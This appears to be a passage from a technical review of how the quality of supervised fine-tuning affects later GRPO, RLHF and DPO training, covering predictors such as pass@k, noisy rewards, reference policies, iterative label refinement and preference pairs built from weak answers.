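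In a linear fit for Llama 3 8B, SFT scores accounted for 43% of the variation in final scores (R² = 0.43). This is a much stronger relationship than the zero correlation Misra and colleagues found, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Two practices made SFT scores especially misleading.

Eight passes through the same examples gave a better score after SFT than two passes, but a visibly worse result after RL. After SFT, a model trained on varied data without repetition scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on repeated data, but it scored 5.94 points higher after RL. Some repetition did help, though. Two passes through half of the examples usually beat one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

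The second was choosing short solutions. These resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its SFT score rises fast. After RL, it scored well below a model trained on a random selection.

SFT raised Qwen3 4B's score substantially, but most of the SFT sets either made no difference to its score after RL or left it lower than RL on the base model alone did. Only sets that included the longest solutions visibly improved the score after RL. Kang and colleagues left this model out of their main statistics and showed its results as examples, so their correlations describe the two models that benefited more consistently from SFT.

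They then looked for better predictors. One was the loss on held-out solutions from the same source as the SFT data. When training repeats the SFT data many times, this loss begins to rise, a sign of overfitting, even while the benchmark score is still improving. Zhou and colleagues saw the same divergence and kept the version that wrote better answers, which was sensible because they had no RL stage to prepare for. The other predictor was the SFT model's pass@64.

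The table shows how well each measure ranked the SFT models by their final results. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
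| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

With a rank correlation of 0.7 or more, ordinary SFT scores are a fair guide when nothing better is available. The sets of models were small (16 Llama and 10 Mistral models in the first comparison), so the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 isn't meaningful. Held-out loss can't rank models trained on different selections of examples, because each selection would need its own test set.

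Pass@k should predict GRPO's results because of how GRPO scores its groups. Averaged over problems, pass@8 is the share of groups of eight that contain at least one right answer. Suppose model A always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving each problem. Model A has twice the SFT score, but its pass@8 is still 40%, and GRPO cannot improve the model. Model B has a pass@8 of 83%, so most of its groups contain something to learn from.

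SFT can turn a model like B into one like A. Every further training pass raises the probability of answers the model has already learned and lowers the probability of others that might also be right. Malladi and colleagues show this in a small navigation task in which each map has eight valid routes and SFT teaches the model which one earns the reward. Standard SFT scored best on a single try, but versions that stopped training on examples once the model had learned them scored much better when given eight tries.

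They then applied the idea to OLMo-3 7B, skipping the examples in each batch whose loss had already fallen most since the start of SFT. This raised pass@16 by up to 16.8 points on coding tests and up to 3.1 points on maths tests. After GRPO, pass@1 was up to 3.9 points higher than with standard SFT. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, the new SFT model scored 1.7 points lower than the standard one at pass@1 but 4.1 points higher at pass@16. Because the experiment changes pass@k directly through the training method, it gives better evidence that the spread of a model's answers matters for RL than a correlation would.

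Other comparisons give mixed results. *PriFT* found that a token-weighting method called DFT gave a better SFT model than standard SFT but gained less from RL, particularly on pass@16. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the SFT method with the strongest starting models generally still led after RL, although weaker methods often improved more during RL. A model can gain more from RL simply because it started lower, so only the final scores can show which SFT stage was better.

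### Stopping SFT early or late

If long SFT narrows a model's answers, it might be best to stop it early. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, in a simulated app where it had to click from one screen to another. The researchers started separate RL runs from checkpoints saved after one to five passes of SFT. The model given one pass started with the lowest reward, learned fastest and finished with the highest reward.

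*From SFT to RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in finding security flaws in code. GRPO helped less as the number of SFT passes increased, and eventually it made the model worse. Success within eight tries also fell sharply. But the model with no SFT finished well behind the others, so the best starting point was a moderate amount of SFT.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They asked a model questions about thousands of invented people, such as what the business partner of a newspaper's new editor does for a living. The prompt gives the editor's name, and the model has to supply the other facts from its training. They used SFT to teach the model two skills separately, recalling facts and using facts from the prompt, and then used GRPO to train it to combine them.

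One experiment compared GRPO runs started from four points in SFT. After 1,000 steps of SFT, the model had not learned enough and did poorly after RL. Results after RL were much better from 2,000 steps and peaked around 3,000. By 4,000 steps, the model had nearly memorised its training data, with a loss of about 0.0004, and its answers had become much more predictable (average entropy fell from 12.92 to 7.13 on the paper's scale). RL still worked as well as before.

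These findings may be compatible. One pass through the navigation data could already be enough to learn that task, while the facts about invented people took thousands of updates, so "early" may mean different things in different studies. The relation between SFT and RL also differs. In the studies where long SFT hurt, both stages trained the model on much the same kind of task, so a model that had settled on one way of answering during SFT started RL with that habit. Cheng and colleagues used RL to teach a combination that was absent from SFT, and memorising the parts does not necessarily determine how the model combines them. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has yet varied the length of SFT and its similarity to the RL task together. The evidence from the navigation task is also thin, since it consists of reward curves during training rather than final test scores.

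In one case from the same study, the SFT score was misleading. One Qwen 1.5B model learned the component skills, and another was trained directly on the combined questions.

| SFT data | Familiar question types, before → after RL (%) | Questions with a new relation, before → after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Component skills | 26.79 → 82.01 | 22.44 → 50.54 |
| Combined questions | 71.85 → 79.25 | 26.14 → 33.12 |

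A developer choosing by SFT score would have picked the second model, which was 45 points ahead on familiar questions but finished behind. The first model's advantage on new relations held across three training runs, with averages of 48.80% and 31.52%. Models that learned only one of the two component skills did not generalize well after RL. A good layout was not enough in this case because SFT had to supply the knowledge and skills that RL later combined, whereas Misra's base model had already learned enough arithmetic in pretraining.

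### When the reward is weak

So far, the rewards have come from correct answer keys. Rahman and colleagues studied RL with scarce or unreliable rewards, using Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles. They tried training on as few as eight problems, using answer keys that contained errors, and replacing the key with a signal from the model itself.

Reinforcement learning on just eight problems was enough to improve some models' broader maths performance. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on maths, gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 over about 300 updates before its training reward levelled off. Llama 3.2 3B's reward levelled off after only 55 updates, and it gained 10.8 points. It had learned to get its eight training problems right without learning as much about maths in general.

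To make the faulty keys, the researchers replaced some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. This is a harsher test than using random wrong answers. A random key would rarely match any of the sampled answers, so the whole group would score zero and the model would learn nothing from it, whereas these keys reward the model's most common mistake every time it appears. Even so, the Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. The Llama models held up with 30% wrong but deteriorated at 50% and above.

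RL mostly failed without an answer key. Rewarding a model for confidence in its own answers eventually made every model worse. Rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer worked only for the Qwen models with extra maths pretraining. If most of a model's answers to the roommates problem are 15, this method trains it to answer 15 every time.

The Llama models lacked faithful reasoning, which means working that supports the final answer. In maths, many of their correct answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them, though the exact shares are uncertain because another language model made these judgements. The researchers had first suspected a lack of variety, but the Llama models' answers were more varied than the Qwen models'. This complicates the advice to preserve variety during SFT, since varied answers help only if some of them contain reasoning worth reinforcing.

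To see whether better preparation would help, Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 maths problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions as targets. They also tried each kind of fine-tuning after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Then they ran RL with eight problems, with 70% of the answer keys wrong, and with majority votes.

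After SFT on final solutions alone, the base model made no progress or got worse in all three cases. After SFT on reasoning traces, it made modest gains with eight problems and with majority votes, but none with faulty answer keys. It made substantial gains in all three only when further pretraining was combined with SFT on reasoning traces. The researchers conclude that SFT on reasoning traces is necessary for learning from weak rewards. The evidence supports this for one Llama model in maths, but the Qwen models still learned with faulty answer keys without any such SFT. The reasoning traces also contained nearly four times as many tokens as the final solutions, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference.

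This is a second limit on "form, then function". The final solutions also showed the model how to set out an answer, but that didn't prepare it to learn from poor rewards. RL with a correct answer key can penalise bad reasoning whenever it leads to a wrong answer. If the key contains errors, RL sometimes rewards the bad reasoning instead, and the model depends more on what it learned before RL.

Rahman and colleagues used only traces that ended in correct answers, so they did not test poor demonstrations and poor rewards together. Both could easily come from the same source. If the contractors who overlooked "twice" in the roommates problem also wrote the answer key, SFT would make 15 the model's usual answer, and the key would list 15 as correct. In a group with six answers of 15 and two of 25, each 15 would score +0.58 and each 25 would score −1.73, so GRPO would train the model away from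 the correct answers it still gave after SFT.

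## How a poor reference policy limits RLHF and DPO

RLHF and DPO both keep the model close to the reference policy, normally the SFT model, because a reward learned from people's choices contains mistakes that training can exploit. If the SFT model is poor, this constraint also keeps the trained model close to its poor behavior.

### The penalised objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the model p that maximises

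average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

over answers sampled from p, where p_ref is the reference policy. As Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) explain in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, β controls the trade-off between earning more reward and staying near the reference. The best possible p has a simple form:

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by a factor that grows with the answer's reward r. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum.

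If the reward in the roommates problem is 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, and β = 0.5, the factor is exp(2) = 7.39 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones. If the reference policy is right 30% of the time, the products are 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 and 0.7, so the trained model is right 2.22 / 2.92 = 76% of the time. If the reference policy is right only 2% of the time, the products are 0.15 and 0.98, so the trained model is right 13% of the time. Raising this second model to 76% would incur a penalty of about 1.2, more than the reward for a right answer.

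Lowering β removes this limit, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1.5 to one kind of bad answer, such as a confident explanation of why John has 15 roommates, and both reference policies produce such an answer once in a thousand tries. The table shows how often the fully trained model is right.

| β | Correct reward, reference right 30% | Correct reward, reference right 2% | Faulty reward, reference right 30% | Faulty reward, reference right 2% |
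|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 13% | 76% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 75% | 95% | 52% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 67% | 12% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

When the reward is correct, a low enough β makes up for poor SFT. When the reward is faulty, accuracy rises and then collapses as β falls, because the policy increasingly favours the answer that the reward overrates. This is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real quality gets worse. Accuracy peaks at about 95% with the better reference but never gets much above 52% with the poorer one.

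These figures apply to training that reaches its optimum, and real runs usually stop earlier. Still, the formula helps explain the recovery from corrupted SFT under verified rewards. Misra and colleagues had an accurate checker and set β to 0.01, so the penalty hardly restricted their models.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

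r(x, y) = β log [ p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The usual model of human choices, called Bradley–Terry, says that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both answers and cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model being trained, p, in place of p* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

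loss = −log σ( β log [ p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log [ p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x) ] )

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β log(p / p_ref), which measures how far the answer's probability has moved from the reference, not how probable the answer now is. Suppose the SFT model, which serves as the reference, gives the preferred answer 2% of the time and the rejected one 60%, and DPO changes these to 6% and 30%. The implicit reward now ranks the pair correctly, but the model still gives the rejected answer five times as often as the preferred one.

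Liu and colleagues found the same gap using a Mistral 7B model after SFT and UltraFeedback, a large set of answer pairs ranked by GPT-4. Before DPO, the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 43.5% of held-out pairs. After DPO with β = 0.1, the implicit reward was right for 71.8% of the pairs, but the model's own probabilities were right for only 49.5%. Reducing β to 0.005 raised the second figure to 70.4%.

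In DPO, β limits the model less than you might expect from the 76% and 13% figures. If one answer in a pair wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding by Azar and colleagues that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more consistent. How far a DPO model moves from its reference therefore also depends on how long it trains and how large its updates are.

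### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

People who find a task too hard to demonstrate may also misjudge other answers to it. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested SFT followed by DPO under these conditions. Most of its experiments used small models in place of people, as Burns and colleagues did.

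For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true answers for half of the training set, then used it to write demonstrations for the other half. To supply the comparisons, they trained a second version of the small model to choose the true answer over worse ones sampled from ten earlier checkpoints of the demonstrator. A larger model then went through SFT on the demonstrations and several rounds of DPO on pairs of its own answers.

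| Task | What the model must do | Scoring | Supervisor → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | solve school maths problems | final number | Gemma 2B → Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B → Llama 3 70B |
| BIRD | write a database query that answers a question | result of running the query | Gemma 2B → Llama 3 70B |
| SaferPaca | follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones | GPT-4o's preference against a reference answer | Gemma 2B → Mistral 7B |

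In all four settings, SFT made the student better than its supervisor but left it well below the same model trained on true answers, so DPO had plenty of room to improve it. But DPO on the small model's comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes made the student worse.

On GSM8K, the researchers replaced the small model's comparisons with those of an oracle, which checks answers against the key and always picks the better one. DPO now improved the same poorly trained SFT model, though it improved a model trained only on the correct demonstrations by more. Poor demonstrations made DPO less effective, but it failed only when the comparisons were also unreliable. Ye and colleagues did not pair good demonstrations with unreliable comparisons, so their results can't show how much good demonstrations would have protected the model from them.

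To find out why DPO failed, they varied β from 0.01 to 10 and used comparisons from the small model, the oracle, or an even mix of the two. With the oracle's comparisons, a smaller β consistently worked better, and the models that moved furthest from the SFT model improved most. With the small model's comparisons, a small β left the student worse than before DPO, and only a narrow range of larger values helped.

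Correcting the mistakes learned in SFT takes a large change to the model, which requires a small β, but a small β is dangerous when the comparisons are unreliable. The right-hand column of the earlier table shows this dilemma. The researchers hypothesised over-optimisation and did not observe it directly, but it fits how the best β changed with the quality of the comparisons.

Ye and colleagues had already helped DPO by keeping only the 15% of comparisons about which the small model was most confident. In the smaller GSM8K setting, DPO reached 36% accuracy after one round with this filter and 32% without it. Versions of the DPO loss designed for noisy preferences helped little. They suggest that these methods suit comparisons flipped at random, while a small model's mistakes are systematic.

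### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the SFT data instead. Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), repeats six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
4. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing target.
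5. Where the annotator prefers the new answer, put it in place of the target. Replace no more than a fixed share of the targets per round (15% in the main experiments), starting with the most confident judgements.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on all of the revised data.

The split in the first step matters because a model given the prompts it was trained on tends to repeat the mistakes in its training targets. It does better than those targets mainly on prompts it hasn't seen.

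An imperfect annotator can still improve the data. Suppose that for 350 prompts exactly one of the two answers is right, the new one in 200 cases and the old target in 150. An annotator who picks the right answer 70% of the time gains 140 correct targets and loses 45. Ye and colleagues say that the data improves as long as the annotator is right more than half the time, but this assumes that the new answers are at least as accurate as the old ones. If the new answer were right in only 150 cases and the old target in 200, an annotator who was right 55% of the time would gain about 83 correct targets and lose 90.

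ILR did better than DPO in all four settings. The table shows GSM8K accuracy when Gemma 2B supervises Mistral 7B. IPO, cDPO and rDPO are the alternative DPO losses.

| Method | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
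| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance, so they don't reliably rank the DPO variants. The gap of nearly four points between ILR and plain DPO by the third round is more convincing, especially as their scores moved in opposite directions. But ILR gained only about two points between its first round and its best, so it recovered only part of the lost performance. ILR helped more on GSM8K when Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B.

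The targets became more accurate from round to round. With oracle comparisons, they approached or passed the accuracy of a model trained on true answers. The comparisons were essential, because replacing the same share of targets without asking the annotator made the models worse on every task.

After one round, the ILR model already had a much larger KL divergence from the original SFT model than the DPO models did. ILR doesn't penalize such divergence, and each round starts again from the base model, so the new model doesn't carry over behaviour learned in the previous round. Mistaken comparisons probably also do less harm in ILR. At worst, a mistake replaces a good target with a bad answer that a model wrote, whereas repeated DPO on mistaken comparisons can keep pushing the model towards whatever feature misled the annotator.

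### Time-limited people instead of small models

The researchers repeated the comparison with human workers and Llama 3 70B. The workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 everyday instructions and could not look anything up. Other workers compared pairs of answers, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair. DPO and ILR each received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds, and GPT-4o judged the trained models.

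One worker who was asked to explain a random forest wrote that it is a forest missing from maps. Another worker then chose the model's explanation, which correctly described a machine learning method. For more than 20% of the instructions in each of the two rounds, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better.

ILR improved the model quickly and steadily. DPO also improved it, unlike in most of the small-model experiments. With a small β the improvement was quick and then levelled off, and with a large β it was slow. The results resembled those for poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, and Ye and colleagues conclude that these answers were still easy to compare in a hurry. The study is therefore better evidence about hurried writing than about tasks that people cannot judge.

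The DPO runs with other values of β were at a disadvantage because their comparisons used answers from the models trained with β = 0.1. Length may also have helped ILR, because the workers' answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's and a GPT-4o judge may favour longer, model-written answers.

### Would a separate reward model help?

Ye and colleagues did not test RLHF with a reward model and PPO, which they list as a limitation. An earlier study, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* by Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), compared RLHF and DPO on preference pairs of uneven quality, but used a language model with only 160 million parameters.

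The SFT model wrote all the answers, and a much larger reward model ranked them. The preferred answer was the best of 16 in the high-quality pairs and the better of two in the low-quality pairs. DPO did worse on an even mix of the two kinds of pairs than on high-quality pairs alone, averaged over five runs, while RLHF with PPO did about equally well on either dataset. Overall, the two methods reached similar scores.

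The way the two methods work could explain the difference. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair, even when that answer is mediocre. PPO has the model write new answers and reinforces those that score well, so it isn't limited to the answers in the pairs. Morimura and colleagues improved DPO by discarding any pair whose preferred answer scored below a fresh answer from the model. But they used the same SFT model throughout, and their comparisons were reliable even when the answers were poor, so we can't infer from their result whether PPO would have succeeded where DPO failed for Ye and colleagues.

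### Using a different reference policy

DPO can use a reference other than the SFT model. Liu and colleagues applied DPO to two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, using either the model itself or a stronger model as the reference. They measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 and reported the best result over several values of β.

| Reference policy | Mistral 7B (%) | Tulu 2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
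| SFT model, before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The SFT model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model improved with one of the two stronger references it was tried with. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained, though four combinations are too few to establish this. Mistral 7B did best with another Mistral model, and Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2, did best with a Llama.

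With the SFT model as the reference, the best β was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for both. When β was lowered to 0.005, Mistral's score fell to 12.36 and Tulu 2's output broke down entirely. With the stronger references that helped, the best β rose to 1, which makes sense if the model has less need to move away from a good reference.

The reference also preserves some of the format learned in SFT. In Mistral, the end-of-text marker lost more probability under DPO than any other common token, and a smaller β lowered its probability further. Replies from the best DPO model were about 75% longer than before training. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the loss, replies became more than three and a half times as long as before training, and the best score fell to 12.84. Removing a poor reference can therefore make the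 model less likely to end its replies.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, improved the reference during training. They split the preference data into parts and ran DPO on one part at a time, using the model from each step as the reference for the next. To explain why this might help, they rewrote the DPO loss as

loss = −log σ( β (γ − γ_ref) ), where γ = log [ p(y_w | x) / p(y_l | x) ]

The reference enters the loss only through γ_ref, the margin by which it favours the preferred answer. Kim and colleagues call this margin a lower bound for the model being trained, which is loose because training pushes the model's margin above the reference's on average but doesn't guarantee it for every pair. Liu and colleagues say the reference can impose an upper limit, which is also loose because DPO models often far outperform their reference, as Mistral did.

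A 10.7-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 69.51 on four benchmarks. Ordinary DPO raised its score to 72.67, and stepwise DPO raised it to 74.31. More than two thirds of the difference between the two methods came from TruthfulQA. The better reference may not explain the gain. Kim and colleagues had put the easier pairs first. When they split the data at random instead, stepwise DPO scored 72.56, no better than ordinary DPO, even though the reference still changed between steps.

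They also found that borrowing a reference model from elsewhere can be risky. On one preference dataset, the average γ_ref was −38.6 for the SFT model and −25.1 after a first step of DPO on other data. For a model already trained on that dataset, it was +84.35, probably because of overfitting. A public model may have been trained on the same pairs without its new users knowing, in which case its margins would make little sense as targets.

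### A gradient argument about the starting point

Feng and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for DPO's sensitivity to poor SFT. Let a be the preferred answer's probability divided by its reference probability, and let b be the same ratio for the rejected answer. Both start at 1. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log [ a^β / (a^β + b^β) ]

Differentiating this gives

|∂loss/∂a| / |∂loss/∂b| = b / a

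If training has raised a to 1.5 and lowered b to 0.5, the loss is three times as sensitive to b as to a. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers faster than to give good ones. An SFT model that rarely gives good answers would then be slow to learn them.

The imbalance depends on measuring changes in the probabilities themselves. When Morimura and colleagues wrote the gradient of the same loss in terms of log-probabilities, the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one had equal weight. But a simpler reason for the sensitivity still holds. The same increase in log-probability might double an answer's probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, which hardly matters, or from 30% to 60%, which matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments to test their argument.

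### Varying SFT before DPO

More recent studies have varied the SFT stage before DPO, but most changed the amount of SFT rather than the quality of the targets. *From SFT to RL*, the study of security flaws in code, started DPO from checkpoints after different numbers of SFT passes. The final success rate was 34.9% higher, in relative terms, after five passes than after one. ORPO, which needs no reference policy, gained only 14.5%. It beat DPO after one pass of SFT but did worse than DPO after more.

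This would be expected if the reference limits what DPO can achieve, but the training pairs could also explain it. The DPO pairs were the SFT model's own answers, so longer SFT improved both the pairs and the reference. The ORPO pairs normally came from a stronger teacher model, which may be why ORPO's results depended less on SFT.

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that SFT before DPO had almost no effect on accuracy. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy after DPO was 89.46% without SFT, 89.77% with three passes of SFT and 90.05% with nine. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be chance. With only two possible labels, preferring the right one to the wrong one is nearly the same task as SFT. Their DPO loss also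 has no reference policy, so the experiment doesn't test how a poor one limits DPO.

A very weak base model can be a poor starting point for DPO. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a 350-million-parameter base model often gave poor or empty replies, and it performed worse after DPO alone than after SFT alone. Adding DPO after SFT helped. The comparison between DPO and SFT is uneven because SFT made two passes through the data and DPO made only one.

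*Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared Llama models fine-tuned on two public collections, Tulu and SmolTalk, and on TuluTalk, the researchers' own selection from such data. The TuluTalk models were the best after SFT and remained the best after DPO. In contrast, Kang and colleagues found that the model with the better SFT score could score lower after RL with verifiable rewards. DPO may preserve the ranking because it keeps models closer to where they started, but the two studies used different tasks and data, and none of the three SFT collections was deliberately poor.

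## Preference pairs made of weak answers

DPO trains a model on the difference between two answers, so the preferred answer doesn't have to be worth copying. A developer who has only weak answers could pair each with an even weaker one and train on the contrast. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such pairs can improve a model even when the preferred answer is no better than what the model already writes, so SFT on it would either make no difference or do harm. The delta is the gap in quality between the two answers.

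### The same answers under SFT and DPO

Geng and colleagues began with UltraFeedback, the set of answer pairs ranked by GPT-4. They removed every answer from models rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' replies. The best remaining source was Vicuna-33B, an older model. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the preferred answers or DPO on the full pairs. The last column of the table averages eight benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares replies with those of a reference model.

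| Model and training | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.0 | 78.2 | 24.9 | 63.9 |
| after SFT | 34.6 | 59.9 | 8.9 | 56.1 |
| after DPO | 43.9 | 81.1 | 26.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.6 | 76.5 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
| after SFT | 34.3 | 68.0 | 12.3 | 54.0 |
| after DPO | 42.2 | 76.2 | 22.4 | 59.0 |

DPO raised the larger model's score by only 0.6 points, but SFT on the same preferred answers lowered it by 7.8. Although the answers were weak, GPT-4 chose between them, so the preference labels were not weak. Part of the drop from SFT may also come from larger updates, since the lowest learning rate the researchers tried for SFT was above the highest they tried for DPO.

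### One more bold heading

The clearest demonstration measures quality by the number of bold section headings in a reply, which a program can count. When Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to include these headings, it wrote 5.9 per reply on average. They then had the same model write replies with an exact number of headings, and trained it on 16,384 examples.

| Training | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Headings per reply afterwards |
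|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on replies with three headings lowered the model's heading count towards three. When DPO instead used pairs in which a three-heading reply was preferred to a two-heading one, the count rose to 81. Both replies had fewer headings than the model's own, but the preferred one always had more than the rejected one, so the model learned to write more. Reversing the pairs lowered the count, and pairs with equal counts had almost no effect.

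The result of 81 also shows a danger of these pairs, which trained the model to add headings without setting a limit. In one printed example, it turned nearly every word into a heading. SFT also had an odd result, as training on targets with nine headings led the model to produce almost 25, which imitation alone can't explain.

To test ordinary answer quality, the researchers next used 50,000 prompts to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family. No preferred answer was therefore better than one the model could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is slight, but the 1.1-point gap between the two orderings suggests that the direction of the quality difference matters here as well.

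### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

For a larger test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers had trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model with DPO. The answers in the original preference data came from much larger models, and GPT-4o judged them, which cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the SFT model and the prompts but replaced the answers and the judge. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. They didn't check which answer was better in any pair.

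In one pair, a girl brings 30 cupcakes for a class with 24 students present, a teacher and an aide. The 3B model correctly answers that 4 are left over, while the 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the larger model gives more detail, or explains an answer that the smaller one only states.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Preferred source: average | Preferred source: GSM8K | Tülu after DPO: average | Tülu after DPO: GSM8K |
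|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. The researchers kept the best of five random seeds for their top recipe, as the Tülu 3 developers did, so its 0.4-point lead over the original data means little. Matching the original data with a 3B model is still striking.

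However, Qwen 3B, the source of these preferred answers, is better at math than the student. It scores 63.1 on MATH, against the SFT model's 31.2, so some of the student's rise to 42.6 may come from seeing better mathematics than its own. The Qwen 1.5B data gives cleaner evidence because its two sources score 66.2 and 39.2 on GSM8K, both well below the student's 76.0. The student still gained 3.8 points.

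The recipe also worked with different labels, a different model and a different training method. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, its labels matched the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9. The same Qwen pairing raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 from that model's original preference data. Replacing DPO with SimPO, a related method that doesn't use a reference policy, gave Tülu a score of 62.4.

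To see how large the delta must be, Geng and colleagues trained the student on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the score gap widened, up to a gap of about 0.55, and wider gaps brought no further gain. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same pattern. Pairs with Qwen 1.5B as the preferred source produced worse results than their delta predicted, which the researchers attributed to that model being much weaker than the student.

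SFT on the preferred answers helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the student, and a stronger source model always gave better results. DPO helped with every source model, but improving the preferred answers beyond the student's level added little. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on the 72B model's answers, but the student had already been through SFT on strong answers and may have had little left to gain from more.

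### How shared errors cancel

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources:

p_DPO(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) × [ p_w(y | x) / p_l(y | x) ]^(1/β)

Here p_w and p_l are the probabilities of answer y in the preferred and the rejected source, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Only the ratio of these two probabilities matters. If both sources give a wrong answer equally often, the ratio is 1, and DPO doesn't train the model toward that answer, however common it is.

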